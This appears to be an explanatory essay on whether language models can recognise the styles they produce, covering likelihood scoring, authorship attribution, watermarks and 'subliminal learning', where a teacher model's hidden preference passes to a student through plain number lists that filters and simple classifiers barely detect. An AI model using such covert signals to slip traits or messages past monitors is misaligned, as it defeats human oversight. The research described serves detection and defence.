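# Can a generative model recognise the styles it can imitate?

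## What does it mean for a model to imitate a style, and to recognise one?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people often use them to imitate styles, for example by asking for a complaint about a parking fine in the style of Jane Austen or a pirate. Recognising whether a finished text has a given style is a different task. It matters to a scholar with an unsigned manuscript and to a forum moderator who has to tell a joke from a threat. A common argument is that if a model can produce a pattern on demand, the pattern is simple enough for the same model to detect. How far that is true depends a good deal on what counts as detecting.

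### How a model writes

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, take the words "So long and thanks for" as their example. With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one of the four at random in proportion to these numbers, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. This procedure is sampling. If the draw gives "all", the likeliest next word is "the", at 0.77, and the probability of the continuation "all the" is the product of the two steps, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A longer text works the same way:

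P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The product for a whole page is minute, so researchers usually add up logarithms instead.

The prompt, which is the text the user supplies, changes these probabilities. "Arr" has almost no chance of being the first word after "Write a plain report" but a considerable chance after "Write as a pirate", and each piratical word then makes the next one more likely. Users can also adjust the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even before the program samples a token. At temperature 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. In the textbook's example, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95. Near zero, the program picks the most likely token every time.

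Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the possible tokens. It is easiest to read as a number of equally likely options. The four-word example above is about as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely words, and at temperature 0.1 that number falls to 1.2.

To make a chatbot, developers first train a base model, which only predicts text, on a huge collection of mostly web pages. They then train it further on requests paired with good answers, and on people's preferences between answers, to produce a post-trained model. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave both kinds of model the first 500 words of a human text to see whether they would keep up its style. The base models continued the text, while the post-trained ones tended to treat it as a problem, answering or summarising it, until instructed to continue.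 Post-training also lowers entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, report that the effective number of options fell from 12 to 1.2 at the start of some answers.

### Style, content and context

Take the sentence "The 8.15 to Leeds left twenty minutes late because a door would not shut." Its content survives in each of these versions:

- Telegram: "8.15 Leeds twenty late. Door stuck."
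- Stage pirate: "Arr, twenty minutes late she slipped her moorings, the 8.15 to Leeds, for a cursed door would not close."
- Official notice: "Owing to a door fault, the 8.15 service to Leeds departed twenty minutes behind schedule."

Style is what changes when the same story is retold in a different way. In 1947, the French writer Raymond Queneau published a book that tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) includes versions of the same anecdote by OpenAI's model GPT-4, one in Cockney and one made of exclamations.

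Scholars disagree on how to define style. *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, by Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues, describes conflicting definitions inside and outside computer science. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) limits style to an individual writer's habits and distinguishes it from register, which varies with the situation, and genre, which varies with the format. *CoCoNUTS* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes vocabulary, sentence length, the order of arguments, tone, and statistical regularities that writers may not notice. The broader sense is more useful for questions about imitation, because a user can ask a model to imitate an official notice as well as Austen. Here, style means any regularity in word choice, syntax, rhythm or tone, as distinct from content.

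Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, a benchmark for systems that measure style, warn that style and content are hard to separate and may overlap. For example, the pirate's word "moorings" is part of both his style and his content.

Imitation means producing text in a style requested through a description, a name, samples or further training. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025) used further training in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*. They trained a small model, GPT-Neo, on sentences by five nineteenth-century novelists, with a short tag before each sentence to mark its author. Afterwards, the tag alone was enough to prompt a new sentence in imitation of Dickens or Melville. Their informal reading of the results also mixes style with content, crediting a Twain imitation for mentioning the Mississippi and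 a Melville imitation for being about men and boys. A model could get these subjects right and still write nothing like Twain or Melville.

Some of what people ask models to imitate is pragmatic, which means that it depends on the context, the speaker and the speaker's intention as well as on the words. Sarcasm is one example. A host who says "You're early" to a guest who arrives ten minutes before dinner means it, but is being sarcastic if the guest is an hour late. Another example is presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted. "Anna stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind this, in which an utterance is evidence of what the speaker intends and the hearer has to infer the rest.

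Stress is a less familiar case. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, starts with the question "Who did Phil give a book to?" The answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits, and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not, although both are good English.

The argument that a model can recognise a style because it can produce it may therefore be stronger for stage-pirate speech than for sarcasm. Stage-pirate speech is recognisable in any context. When a model writes a sarcastic line on request, the intention is given in the request, but a reader who finds the line elsewhere has to infer the intention, sometimes without the original context.

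### Three ways to get a verdict from a model

Recognising a style means distinguishing text that has it from text that lacks it. Researchers get this judgement from a language model by scoring likelihoods, prompting the model to judge, or using a trained detector.

Likelihood scoring reuses the probabilities that drive the writing. Instead of drawing tokens, the researcher feeds in a finished text, records the probability of each token, and repeats this with a different prompt in front. The text counts as piratical if

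log P(text | "Write as a pirate") − log P(text | "Write plainly")

is above zero, or above some stricter threshold. Suppose "Arr" has a probability of 0.05 after the pirate prompt and 0.00005 after the plain one. That single token then favours the pirate by a factor of 1,000. No separate machinery is involved, as *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) points out: the same weights, the numbers that training sets, serve for writing and for scoring. The paper nonetheless denies that this puts the two abilities on a level. A model can give "the cat sat on the mat" a high probability without identifying its grammatical structure. The same caution holds for style, since a probability is not a label and becomes one only through the comparison of prompts. The choice of prompts matters too. Marklová and colleagues had a model write poems about animals and then rescored the same tokens under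 other prompts, and the probabilities moved further when the new prompt asked for a rating than when it reworded the request to write.

In a prompted judgement, the researcher asks the model a yes-or-no question ("Is this text in the style of a pirate?") or gives it a forced choice between two texts. The model still predicts the next token, but it predicts a word about the text, whereas in likelihood scoring it predicts the text itself. For example, Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify a sentence by inserting it into the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence … is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared the two approaches directly. Pasternak suggests, while conceding that the terms are anthropomorphic, that probabilities test production and prompts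 test comprehension. Models may favour whichever option comes first in a prompt, so Pasternak ran every forced choice twice with the order swapped.

A trained detector is a classifier that researchers fit to labelled examples. Rezaei and colleagues fitted one to real sentences by their five novelists, and it identified the right author 87% of the time. This shows that the five can be told apart from single sentences, but it doesn't show whether GPT-Neo, which wrote the imitations, can recognise their styles, because the detector was a different network. A detector trained on the generator's own activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, would be more direct evidence. If it succeeded, it would show that the model contains the information needed to tell the styles apart, but not that the model uses this information when a user asks it to identify a style.

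These methods can disagree about the same model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The models' probabilities and their answers to prompts both identified the grammatical sentence well above chance, but the two sets of results agreed only weakly (Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Pasternak found that small models did better when measured by probabilities and some larger ones did better when prompted. Neither study is about style, so they show only that the methods can disagree. Still, that makes a claim such as "the model recognises sarcasm" incomplete without the method used to test it.

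### What a score is worth

The chance level is the score expected from guessing. It is 50% for a choice between two texts and 20% for a choice among five equally common authors, so 87% is a stronger result in the second case. Sometimes the real baseline is higher than chance. When Pasternak removed the context meant to decide each answer, the larger models still scored slightly above 50%, so the sentences alone contained some information about the answer.

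Tests often use equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but real forums don't have such an even split. The share of texts that really have the style is called the base rate. A detector that catches 90% of sarcastic comments and wrongly flags 10% of sincere ones would score 90% on a balanced test. But if only 20 comments in 1,000 were sarcastic, it would catch 18 of them and also flag 98 sincere ones (false positives), so only about one flag in six would be right.

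A detector's score also depends on which texts without the style it is tested on. A pirate detector that counts nautical words might get 95 out of 100 right when those texts are weather reports from inland towns, but only 55 out of 100 when they are pages from a sober history of piracy. The history pages are hard negatives, which are texts that lack the style but closely resemble texts that have it. Rivera Soto and colleagues use the same idea in part of their benchmark, where a distractor shares the topic of the target texts but not their style, so a system that relies on subject matter will pick the distractor.

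### The claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the claim is that a model can recognise whatever it can produce on demand. The weak form is that production is evidence that recognition is feasible, so learning that a model writes good pirate prose should raise one's confidence that some way of using that model will pick out pirate prose. An argument from Bayes' rule supports the weak form but is not enough to establish the strong form.

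A single counterexample would refute the strong form if it met three conditions. People, or a detector fitted to real examples, must agree that the model's imitations have the style. The model must then score near chance at telling texts in that style from hard negatives. The style must also be the same in both halves of the test, because a model that writes only a caricature of sarcasm and then misses real people's dry remarks has not shown that it can produce the kind of sarcasm it missed. A better-worded question or likelihood scoring might have succeeded where the prompt failed, but defending the strong form this way gives up most of its practical value, because someone who uses a chatbot to spot sarcasm relies on its prompted judgement.

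A model that is worse than people at choosing the right answer is not a counterexample of this kind, because it can still do far better than chance. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with humans. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat the humans at generating answers but lost to them at choosing the right one. This counts against expecting the two skills to be in the same proportion in models as in people.

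Individual failures don't refute the weak form, because it is a claim about evidence. It would be false if, across many styles and models, skill at producing a style did not predict success at recognising it by any of the three methods. Recognition without production contradicts neither form, since the claim runs only from production to recognition. Many readers, for example, can recognise a Melville sentence without being able to write one. But if models recognised the styles they cannot write as reliably as the ones they can, the ability to produce a style would not be evidence of the ability to recognise it.

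## Why should the ability to produce a style bring the ability to detect it?

The claim that a model can recognise whatever it can produce usually arrives as a single thought. Written out, it has six steps:

1. Given a short request, the model writes text that has the style.
2. The request therefore makes text in that style more probable than a plain request would.
3. The same model can compute both probabilities for any finished text, whoever wrote it.
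4. Comparing the two probabilities separates text that has the style from text that lacks it.
5. Because a short request was enough, the pattern is simple, and simple patterns are easy to detect.
6. So the model can recognise the style when a user asks it to.

Step 2, that the request changes the probabilities, is almost true by definition, since a request that left every probability unchanged could not change what the model samples. Step 3, that the model can score any text, holds because likelihood scoring uses the same probabilities the model samples from when it writes. Models that write out a hidden chain of reasoning before they answer are an exception. The probability of their final answer is a sum over every chain that could have led to it, and nobody can compute that sum for a real text. A researcher can score the text with the reasoning switched off, but the score then applies to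 the model without reasoning, which writes slightly differently.

The other steps need more work.

### A classifier made of two prompts

Suppose that a text is either pirate talk or plain prose. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the wording should move a reader's opinion:

odds of pirate after reading = odds of pirate before reading × p(text | pirate) ÷ p(text | plain)

The odds before reading come from the base rate. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is under one hypothesis than under the other. The model provides both the numerator and the denominator. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference that likelihood scoring computes, and each token raises or lowers it a little. With natural logarithms, this difference is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

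Small advantages per token add up quickly. Suppose the log-probability of each token in a pirate text is on average 0.05 nats higher after the pirate prompt than after the plain one, which makes the token about 5% more probable. Over 200 tokens the total is 10 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 22,000 to 1. If only 1% of the texts in a collection are pirate talk, this raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 222 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. Over 20 tokens the total is only 1 nat, which raises the probability from 1% to about 2.7%. The probability reaches 50% at 4.6 nats, or about 92 tokens.

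Individual texts vary around these averages. If the tokens contribute small and roughly independent amounts, the variance of the total is twice its mean. The total for 200-token pirate texts then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats, and one in nine of these texts falls below 4.6 nats. Among 10,000 texts of this length, 100 of them pirate texts, a detector with a threshold of 4.6 nats would find about 89 of the pirate texts and wrongly flag about five others. With 20-token texts, it would find fewer than one in a hundred of the pirate texts.

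The average advantage is certain to be positive only for text that the model itself sampled after the pirate prompt. For such text, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's two ways of writing, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The argument therefore holds for the model's own output. If a prompt changes how the model writes, comparing a text's probabilities under the two prompts will pick out what the model writes after that prompt, and no other test for telling the two sources apart misses fewer cases at the same rate of false alarms. The test improves with length as long as the difference persists beyond the opening words. Extending the argument to text written by a person requires further premises.

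Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, supply some of them in the course of explaining why models state falsehoods. They divide plausible texts into a valid set V and a set of errors E. Any language model becomes a classifier if one calls a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. On a test that mixes valid texts with random errors in equal parts, they prove that

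share of the model's output that is invalid ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

So a model that rarely writes invalid text must also be good at telling valid text from invalid text. If 4% of what a model writes is invalid and the last two terms are negligible, the classifier is wrong at most 2% of the time. The mathematics is the same with "piratical" in place of "valid".

Two features of the theorem limit its use for style. First, its negatives are random errors, such as "Greatings. How kan eye help?", and a text picked at random from everything that isn't pirate talk will seldom be a hard case like a sober history of piracy. Second, δ has to be small, where δ is the gap between how often the model produces texts that it rates above the threshold and how often real writers produce them. A model that only recites three memorised pirate speeches never makes a mistake, but nearly all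 real pirate talk falls below its threshold, so δ is close to 1 and the inequality guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about models that only repeat their training text. Recognition is supported by the ability to produce the style in its full variety, which is more than most people check when they admire an imitation.

### What a short instruction shows

"Write as a pirate" is four words long. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) gives GPT-4's vocabulary as 100,277 tokens, so a token carries at most about 17 bits and a four-token instruction at most 68. Given the model, 68 bits are therefore enough to describe the style, however long it would take to explain pirate talk to somebody who had never heard it. Nearly all the information is in the model's weights, and the instruction only selects it.

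A short description does limit how much text a detector needs. There are about 2⁶⁸ possible four-token instructions, and singling out one of them takes about 47 nats of evidence. If the text favours the right instruction over each alternative by 0.05 nats per token, a little under 1,000 tokens is enough. A reader could therefore identify the instruction behind two pages of prose, or one with the same effect, without knowing in advance what style to look for.

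The argument from simplicity does not limit the computation needed to detect a style. A machine that tried a billion instructions a second would need more than 9,000 years to try every possible one. Someone who already suspects pirate talk needs only two passes over the text, one with the pirate prompt and one with the plain prompt. The argument therefore works much better for "Is this in style X?" than for "What is unusual about how this is written?"

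Even a reader with the right description can face a hard computation. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever compiled the page could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the page sees the product first and has to factor it, which is very hard for large numbers. The essay concludes that predicting a particular text can take more intelligence than generating a realistic one. This holds for the person who starts with the primes, but a language model writes from left to right, so it would also have to factor the product to write the list. Scoring a text is harder than writing it when a system can write the text in an easier order than the one in which it has to judge it.

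### Where the inference can break

Asked for sarcasm, a model writes what it has learned to write after such requests, which may not be how sarcastic people write. Take some invented figures. Suppose that 40% of the model's sarcastic comments open with "Oh", against 1% of its plain ones and 2% of real sarcastic comments. An opening "Oh" is then worth 3.7 nats in favour of sarcasm, and any other opening is worth 0.5 nats against it. On the model's own sarcasm the opening contributes 1.2 nats on average in the right direction. On real sarcasm it contributes 0.4 nats in the wrong one, because 98 comments in 100 lack the "Oh" that the model expects. In general,

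average evidence on real texts = KL(real ‖ plain) − KL(real ‖ imitation)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The comparison points the right way only if real examples are closer to the model's imitation than to its plain prose. Otherwise the classifier finds the caricature and rejects the real thing. Whether models' sarcasm is in fact this stereotyped is a question for tests on real comments.

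A model that imitates a style well may still have only a caricature of it, because it can produce typical examples without knowing the style's limits. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study an abstract version of this problem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. An algorithm sees a sequence of correct examples from an unknown language, meaning a set of permitted strings that belongs to a list of candidate sets. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm can always learn to produce new correct examples. Karbasi and colleagues prove that judging whether someone else's output stays within the language is as hard as identifying the language, which is impossible for most lists of candidates. Detection becomes possible for any list if the algorithm also sees incorrect strings labelled as incorrect.

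For example, suppose the rule is either "any whole number" or "any whole number from −1 upwards", "from −2 upwards" and so on. A writer who always offers a number larger than any seen so far is right under all of these rules. A judge who has seen numbers as low as −40 cannot tell whether −41 is allowed, and more correct examples only lower the number at which the judge becomes unsure. Language models have an advantage over this judge because their training text is full of prose that is plainly not pirate talk. The theorem shows that the ability to produce a style can exist without the ability to detect it, but not that this happens for any particular style.

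The plain prompt is a second weak point. "Write plainly" has to represent everything that isn't pirate talk, and it represents a history of piracy poorly. Suppose a page of such a history has a log-probability of −600 nats after the pirate prompt, −640 after the plain one and −560 after "Write a history of piracy". A detector with only the first two prompts would classify the page as pirate talk by a margin of 40 nats. Adding the third prompt would make it classify the page as a history by 33 nats, even if only one non-pirate text in a thousand is a history of this kind. The denominator should be an average over everything the text could be, weighted by how common each possibility is, and someone has to list those possibilities. The problem is smaller when the candidates are already known, as when researchers attribute a text by training one model per author.

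The wording alone may not reveal pragmatic phenomena such as sarcasm. A sincere host and a sarcastic one are about equally likely to say "You're early", so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the reader has only the base rate to go on. Telling the model when the guest arrived helps only if its probabilities respond to that context in the right way, which is a separate ability from writing sarcastic lines on request.

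The argument has another gap when the model is prompted for a judgement. Bayes' rule would tie the model's "yes" or "no" to the probability it assigns the text if both came from one joint distribution over labels and texts. Training does not enforce this, because a request followed by pirate talk and a passage of pirate talk followed by a question are different documents, and the model learns to continue each from whatever similar documents it has met. A perfect predictor of both would be consistent, but real models need not be. For grammar, Song and colleagues found only weak agreement between models' prompted judgements and the probabilities they assign to text. Step 6 therefore doesn't follow from the earlier steps, even if they are all true.

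### Patterns that are easy to make and hard to find

Making samples can be much easier than judging them. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes a generator, which turns random bits into samples, from an evaluator, which computes the probability of a given sample. It describes a simple machine that has a small generator but almost certainly no small evaluator.

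A small version of it tosses three coins, A, B and C, and one extra coin for each pair of them, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. For each pair it prints two digits. The first is the value of the pair's extra coin. The second is 1 if the extra coin or either coin of the pair is 1, and 0 otherwise. Producing a sample takes six tosses. One possible output has first digits of 0 for AB, 0 for BC and 1 for AC, with every second digit 1. The extra coins give those first digits with probability 1/8. The second digit for AC is then always 1, but the other two are both 1 only if A or B is 1 and B or C is 1. Five of the eight settings of A, B and C satisfy both conditions, so the probability of this output is 1/8 × 5/8, or 5/64.

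Anybody can list the eight settings of three coins, but 100 coins have 2¹⁰⁰ settings, and each choice of pairs creates a different counting problem. Kearns and colleagues show that computing these probabilities is #P-hard, which means that an efficient method would also solve a large family of counting problems that nobody expects to be solvable efficiently. They also give an efficient algorithm that reconstructs the entire machine from its output. Knowing exactly how something is made therefore does not always make it possible to calculate efficiently how probable a given output is. An ordinary language model does not have this problem, because it computes a probability for every token it writes, and a detector does not need exact probabilities anyway.

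Another of their constructions is closer to a style that one can copy but not recognise. Someone chooses two secret primes and publishes their product N. Some numbers are squares in arithmetic modulo N, where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. If N is 21, then 1, 4 and 16 are squares and 5 is not. Multiplying a non-square by a square gives another non-square, such as 5 × 4 = 20. A copier with one example of a non-square can therefore make new ones by multiplying it by random squares. But when N has hundreds of digits and the non-squares are suitably chosen, nobody knows an efficient way to tell them from squares without the two primes, so the copier cannot recognise non-squares that someone else made.

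The copier in the proof also keeps all its examples and varies them. Kearns and colleagues conjecture that no much shorter set of instructions would work. When a user pastes in twenty pages of someone's letters and gets a good imitation, that does not show that the pattern has a short description, whereas a good imitation from the writer's name alone would.

Christ and colleagues go further and add a watermark to a language model's output, a hidden pattern that lets the maker of the text identify it later. In their simplest scheme, the program holds a secret key, a short random string that determines a function from texts to, say, ten binary digits. The program has the model draft answers until the function returns ten zeros for one of them, which takes 1,024 drafts on average, and it outputs that draft. Anyone with the key can check a text by applying the function once, and an unrelated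 text passes by chance one time in 1,024.

Without the key, the function's results look random to any test that runs in a reasonable time, so the choice of drafts also looks random and the chosen answers look like ordinary ones. Christ and colleagues call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the marked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage, even when it can send any questions to both. Their proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The scheme also needs entropy, because if the model has only one possible answer to a question, there are no other drafts to choose from and the program has to leave the answer unmarked.

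Their main scheme does not need the thousand drafts. It treats text as a string of binary digits and uses the key to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each position. The program writes a 1 if that number is no greater than the model's probability of a 1, so a digit with a 30% chance of being 1 is still 1 about 30% of the time. Somebody with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the digits follow them, without the prompt or the model's probabilities. The detector's score averages 1 per digit on unrelated text and 1.69 on marked text in which each digit was equally likely to be 0 or 1.

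Whether this refutes the claim about production and recognition depends on where the key is. A system that contains the key can both write and recognise the pattern. But the key can belong to the sampling program instead of the network. The network then supplies every probability used to generate the text, but has no better chance of detecting the mark than a reader without the key. The inference from simplicity also fails here. A 256-bit key describes the pattern completely, but there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, which is too many to try.

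### A pattern that nobody set out to hide

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is harder to dismiss as a cryptographer's trick. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a standing instruction that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything else. Then they train a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student is often more likely than before to name cats as its favourite animal.

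If style includes statistical regularities that writers don't notice, then "numbers as a cat-lover would write them" is a style. The teacher produces it on demand, but it is very hard to see. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. A student based on Qwen named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary lists, and in about 78% after training on lists by a teacher told to love Trump. They also fitted a simple classifier to tell a panda-lover's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it picked out the panda-lover's 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

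Checking what numbers stand for is no substitute for recognising the style of a list. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether lists of numbers came from a model with a leaning towards cats, in order to remove the suspicious ones. Its instructions listed clues such as 9, for a cat's nine lives, and 24, for its whiskers. A filter like this removes hidden references to a subject, but would miss a pattern unrelated to what the numbers stand for.

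The model's own probabilities contain much more information. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that the teacher's own standing instruction gives its lists a higher expected log-probability than any other instruction would. The proof is the Bayes argument again, since any other instruction loses by a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It assumes that the teacher sampled at temperature 1 and that nobody filtered the results. On lists they had set aside, they also measured a loss (average negative log-probability) of 0.410 with the teacher's instruction and 0.523 with none. Researchers normally report such losses per token, which would make the advantage 0.113 nats per token, more than twice the figure in the pirate example. A list of 40 tokens would then favour the teacher's instruction over none by about 90 to 1 on average. Some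 of the gap may come from formatting, and the near-chance classifier worked on another team's lists, but likelihood scoring seems able to find a style here that a simple classifier misses.

That test works only if the researcher already knows which instruction to try. To find one from scratch, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of the lists and scores for its earlier guesses, and had it propose instructions over many rounds. In 20 runs, none of its proposals named the animal; one was for "a strict numeric puzzle solver". With their own method, they recovered the animal's name in 18 of 20 runs. They first put 128 adjustable vectors where the instruction would go and tune them to make the lists as probable as possible. They then prompt the same model to state its instruction in words, and build up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that most raise the probability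 of the lists.

So a model can put into words what its probabilities contain, but here this required an optimisation that no user performs when asking a chatbot a question. GPT-5.4-mini had not written the lists, so its failure is stronger evidence about outside readers than about the teacher. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found another method that doesn't require guessing the preference. They trained the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and looked for the change in its weights that was most consistent across them. Amplifying that change made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Neither method resembles reading a text and saying what is odd about it.

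The effect on students is fragile. Most of these experiments train a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA, rather than the weights themselves. Nief and colleagues found that the student doesn't pick up the preference if the add-on is too small or too large, or if they train all the weights. The effect also depends on the standing instruction. In one setting, a student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of its answers when the instruction matched the one used in training, but in only 13% with no instruction. van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost no effect in one of their three models. These results are a reason to doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes on a preference, but not to doubt that the lists contain it, since Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's instruction even from lists that had left their students almost unchanged.

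One suggestion is that numbers can reflect a love of owls because some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises that of another with no related meaning. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) examines two pairs from earlier work, 087 with owls and 747 with eagles. It tells a small Llama model that it loves 087, then checks whether owls become more likely as the model's favourite animal. The link was missing for cats, dogs, dolphins and elephants, so entanglement is probably only part of the explanation. If it explains even part of the effect, the regularity comes from how one model happens to store its vocabulary, and a person or an unrelated model would have little reason to notice it.

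### Are ordinary styles different?

The obvious objection to all these cases is that ordinary styles are not designed to be hidden. An official notice has to look official, and an audience has to be able to recognise a stage pirate. This is a good objection to the examples of the secret primes and the watermark. Cryptographers chose those patterns because detecting them is infeasible, so the two examples are not evidence of how often a pattern that arose for other reasons will be hard to detect.

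Besides simplicity, a familiar name is a reason to expect a model to recognise a style. "Pirate" works as a short instruction because people noticed a way of talking and named it, which shows that readers can recognise it. The training text probably contains the label before and after examples, along with parodies, reviews and complaints that describe the style's distinctive features. A model that learned to write pirate talk from this text could also have learned to identify it. An instruction to love cats while writing numbers is just as short, but it doesn't name a style that people already recognise. A familiar name is therefore better evidence that a model can recognise a style than the shortness of the instruction.

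The reply is less convincing for styles that nobody displays on purpose. Nobody designed the pattern in subliminal learning, yet it was almost invisible. Novelists intend neither to hide nor to display their habits with commas and small words. Some writers, such as forgers, ghostwriters and people who like deadpan irony, do want concealment. The comparison of probabilities can also fail on an obvious style if the model has learned an exaggerated version of it, or if the comparison leaves out another explanation for the text, such as that it comes from a history of piracy.

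## Do a generator's own probabilities pick out the style?

The Bayes argument is easiest to test when the possible sources of a text are known and each has its own model. A researcher scores the text under every model and checks whether the true source's model assigns it the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest loss.

### One model per author

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, ran this test on Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. For each author, they set one book aside and trained a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on the author's other books. They trained each model from scratch, so it learned only from that author's text. They gave every model 643,041 training tokens. Otherwise, the Dickens model would have had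 over six times as much text as the Thompson model and might have predicted everyone's prose better. For a similar reason, they stopped training each model when its loss on the training text reached 3.0 nats per token, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

They then scored the books they had set aside under all eight models and attributed each book to the author whose model gave the lowest loss. They repeated the procedure ten times with different random choices of book and training passages. Every attribution was correct, whereas guessing would be right one time in eight.

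Using whole books makes this test easy. An Oz book has about 50,000 tokens, so an advantage of only 0.001 nats per token, a fiftieth of the figure in the pirate example, would add up to 50 nats. The books also differ in subject, so a model that had learned only that Melville writes about ships would do well at telling him from Austen.

The fifteenth Oz book is a better test of style, because both candidates wrote about Oz. It first appeared as Baum's work, but scholars now credit it to Thompson. The models trained on Thompson's Oz books gave it a lower loss than those trained on Baum's, consistent with that attribution. The right author's models also gave the lower loss on one non-Oz book by each writer, so they had learned more than that writer's version of Oz.

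To find out which words mattered, Stropkay and colleagues altered the books in three ways and retrained all the models each time. Models trained on only content words, such as nouns and verbs, reliably distinguished six of the eight authors from the rest. Models trained on only function words, such as "the" and "of", distinguished five, and those trained on books with each word replaced by its part of speech distinguished three. These counts come from a statistical test on the losses, so they can't be converted into a percentage of books correctly attributed. The function-word result is the clearest evidence that the models had learned style, since function words reveal little about a book's subject.

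The ability to recognise an author also came early in training. For seven of the eight authors, the model gave its own author's unseen book a reliably lower loss than other authors' books after one or two rounds of training, each of about 655,000 tokens. Twain's model took 77 rounds. After only one or two rounds, a model has probably learned little more than which words its author uses often, and could hardly write a passable sentence. This fits the claim that recognition follows from production, but it also means that likelihood scoring can recognise a style without a model good enough to imitate it.

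### Shorter texts

Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, applied the same idea to texts of more ordinary length. They further trained a separate copy of a pretrained GPT-2 on each candidate's writing, then attributed a text to the candidate whose copy gave it the lowest perplexity. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options, so the lowest perplexity is also the lowest loss.

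On posts by 50 bloggers, averaging only 122 tokens, the method was right 83.6% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. On film reviews by 62 people, averaging 349 tokens, it reached 99.5%. It was less accurate on news than on reviews, scoring 94.5% on long articles by 13 writers and only 74.9% on articles of about 500 tokens by 50 journalists. Length is evidently not the only factor, since the blog posts were much shorter than the 50 journalists' articles. The dataset had about 1,300 texts for each blogger, but only 100 for each of these journalists. Accuracy also varied a great deal between individuals, from 100% for some of the journalists to 14% for one of them.

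A much simpler classifier, which counts short sequences, did almost as well, averaging 87.0% over the four datasets compared with 88.1% for the language models. It was better on both sets of news articles. So the probabilities do reflect an author's style, but they identify it only slightly better than counting does.

Subject matter could still be helping to identify the author. Character names and other obvious clues to topic were masked in the datasets, but the rest of the vocabulary remained. In one blog post about a new fast-food restaurant, the strongest evidence for the right author was the word "towns", which the blogger used to mean the people of other places. Huang and colleagues read this as a rhetorical habit, and it may be one, but the word would also point to a blogger who often writes about small towns.

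They also rescored the texts using one class of word at a time. Nouns did better than every other class except punctuation, although researchers who study authorship have long preferred function words. However, accuracy closely tracked how common each class was (rank correlation above 0.95). Huang and colleagues reply that they averaged over the tokens in each class, so common classes did not count for more. But averages over more tokens are less noisy, which alone would favour common classes. The result shows that nouns are useful, but not that a single noun reveals more than a single preposition.

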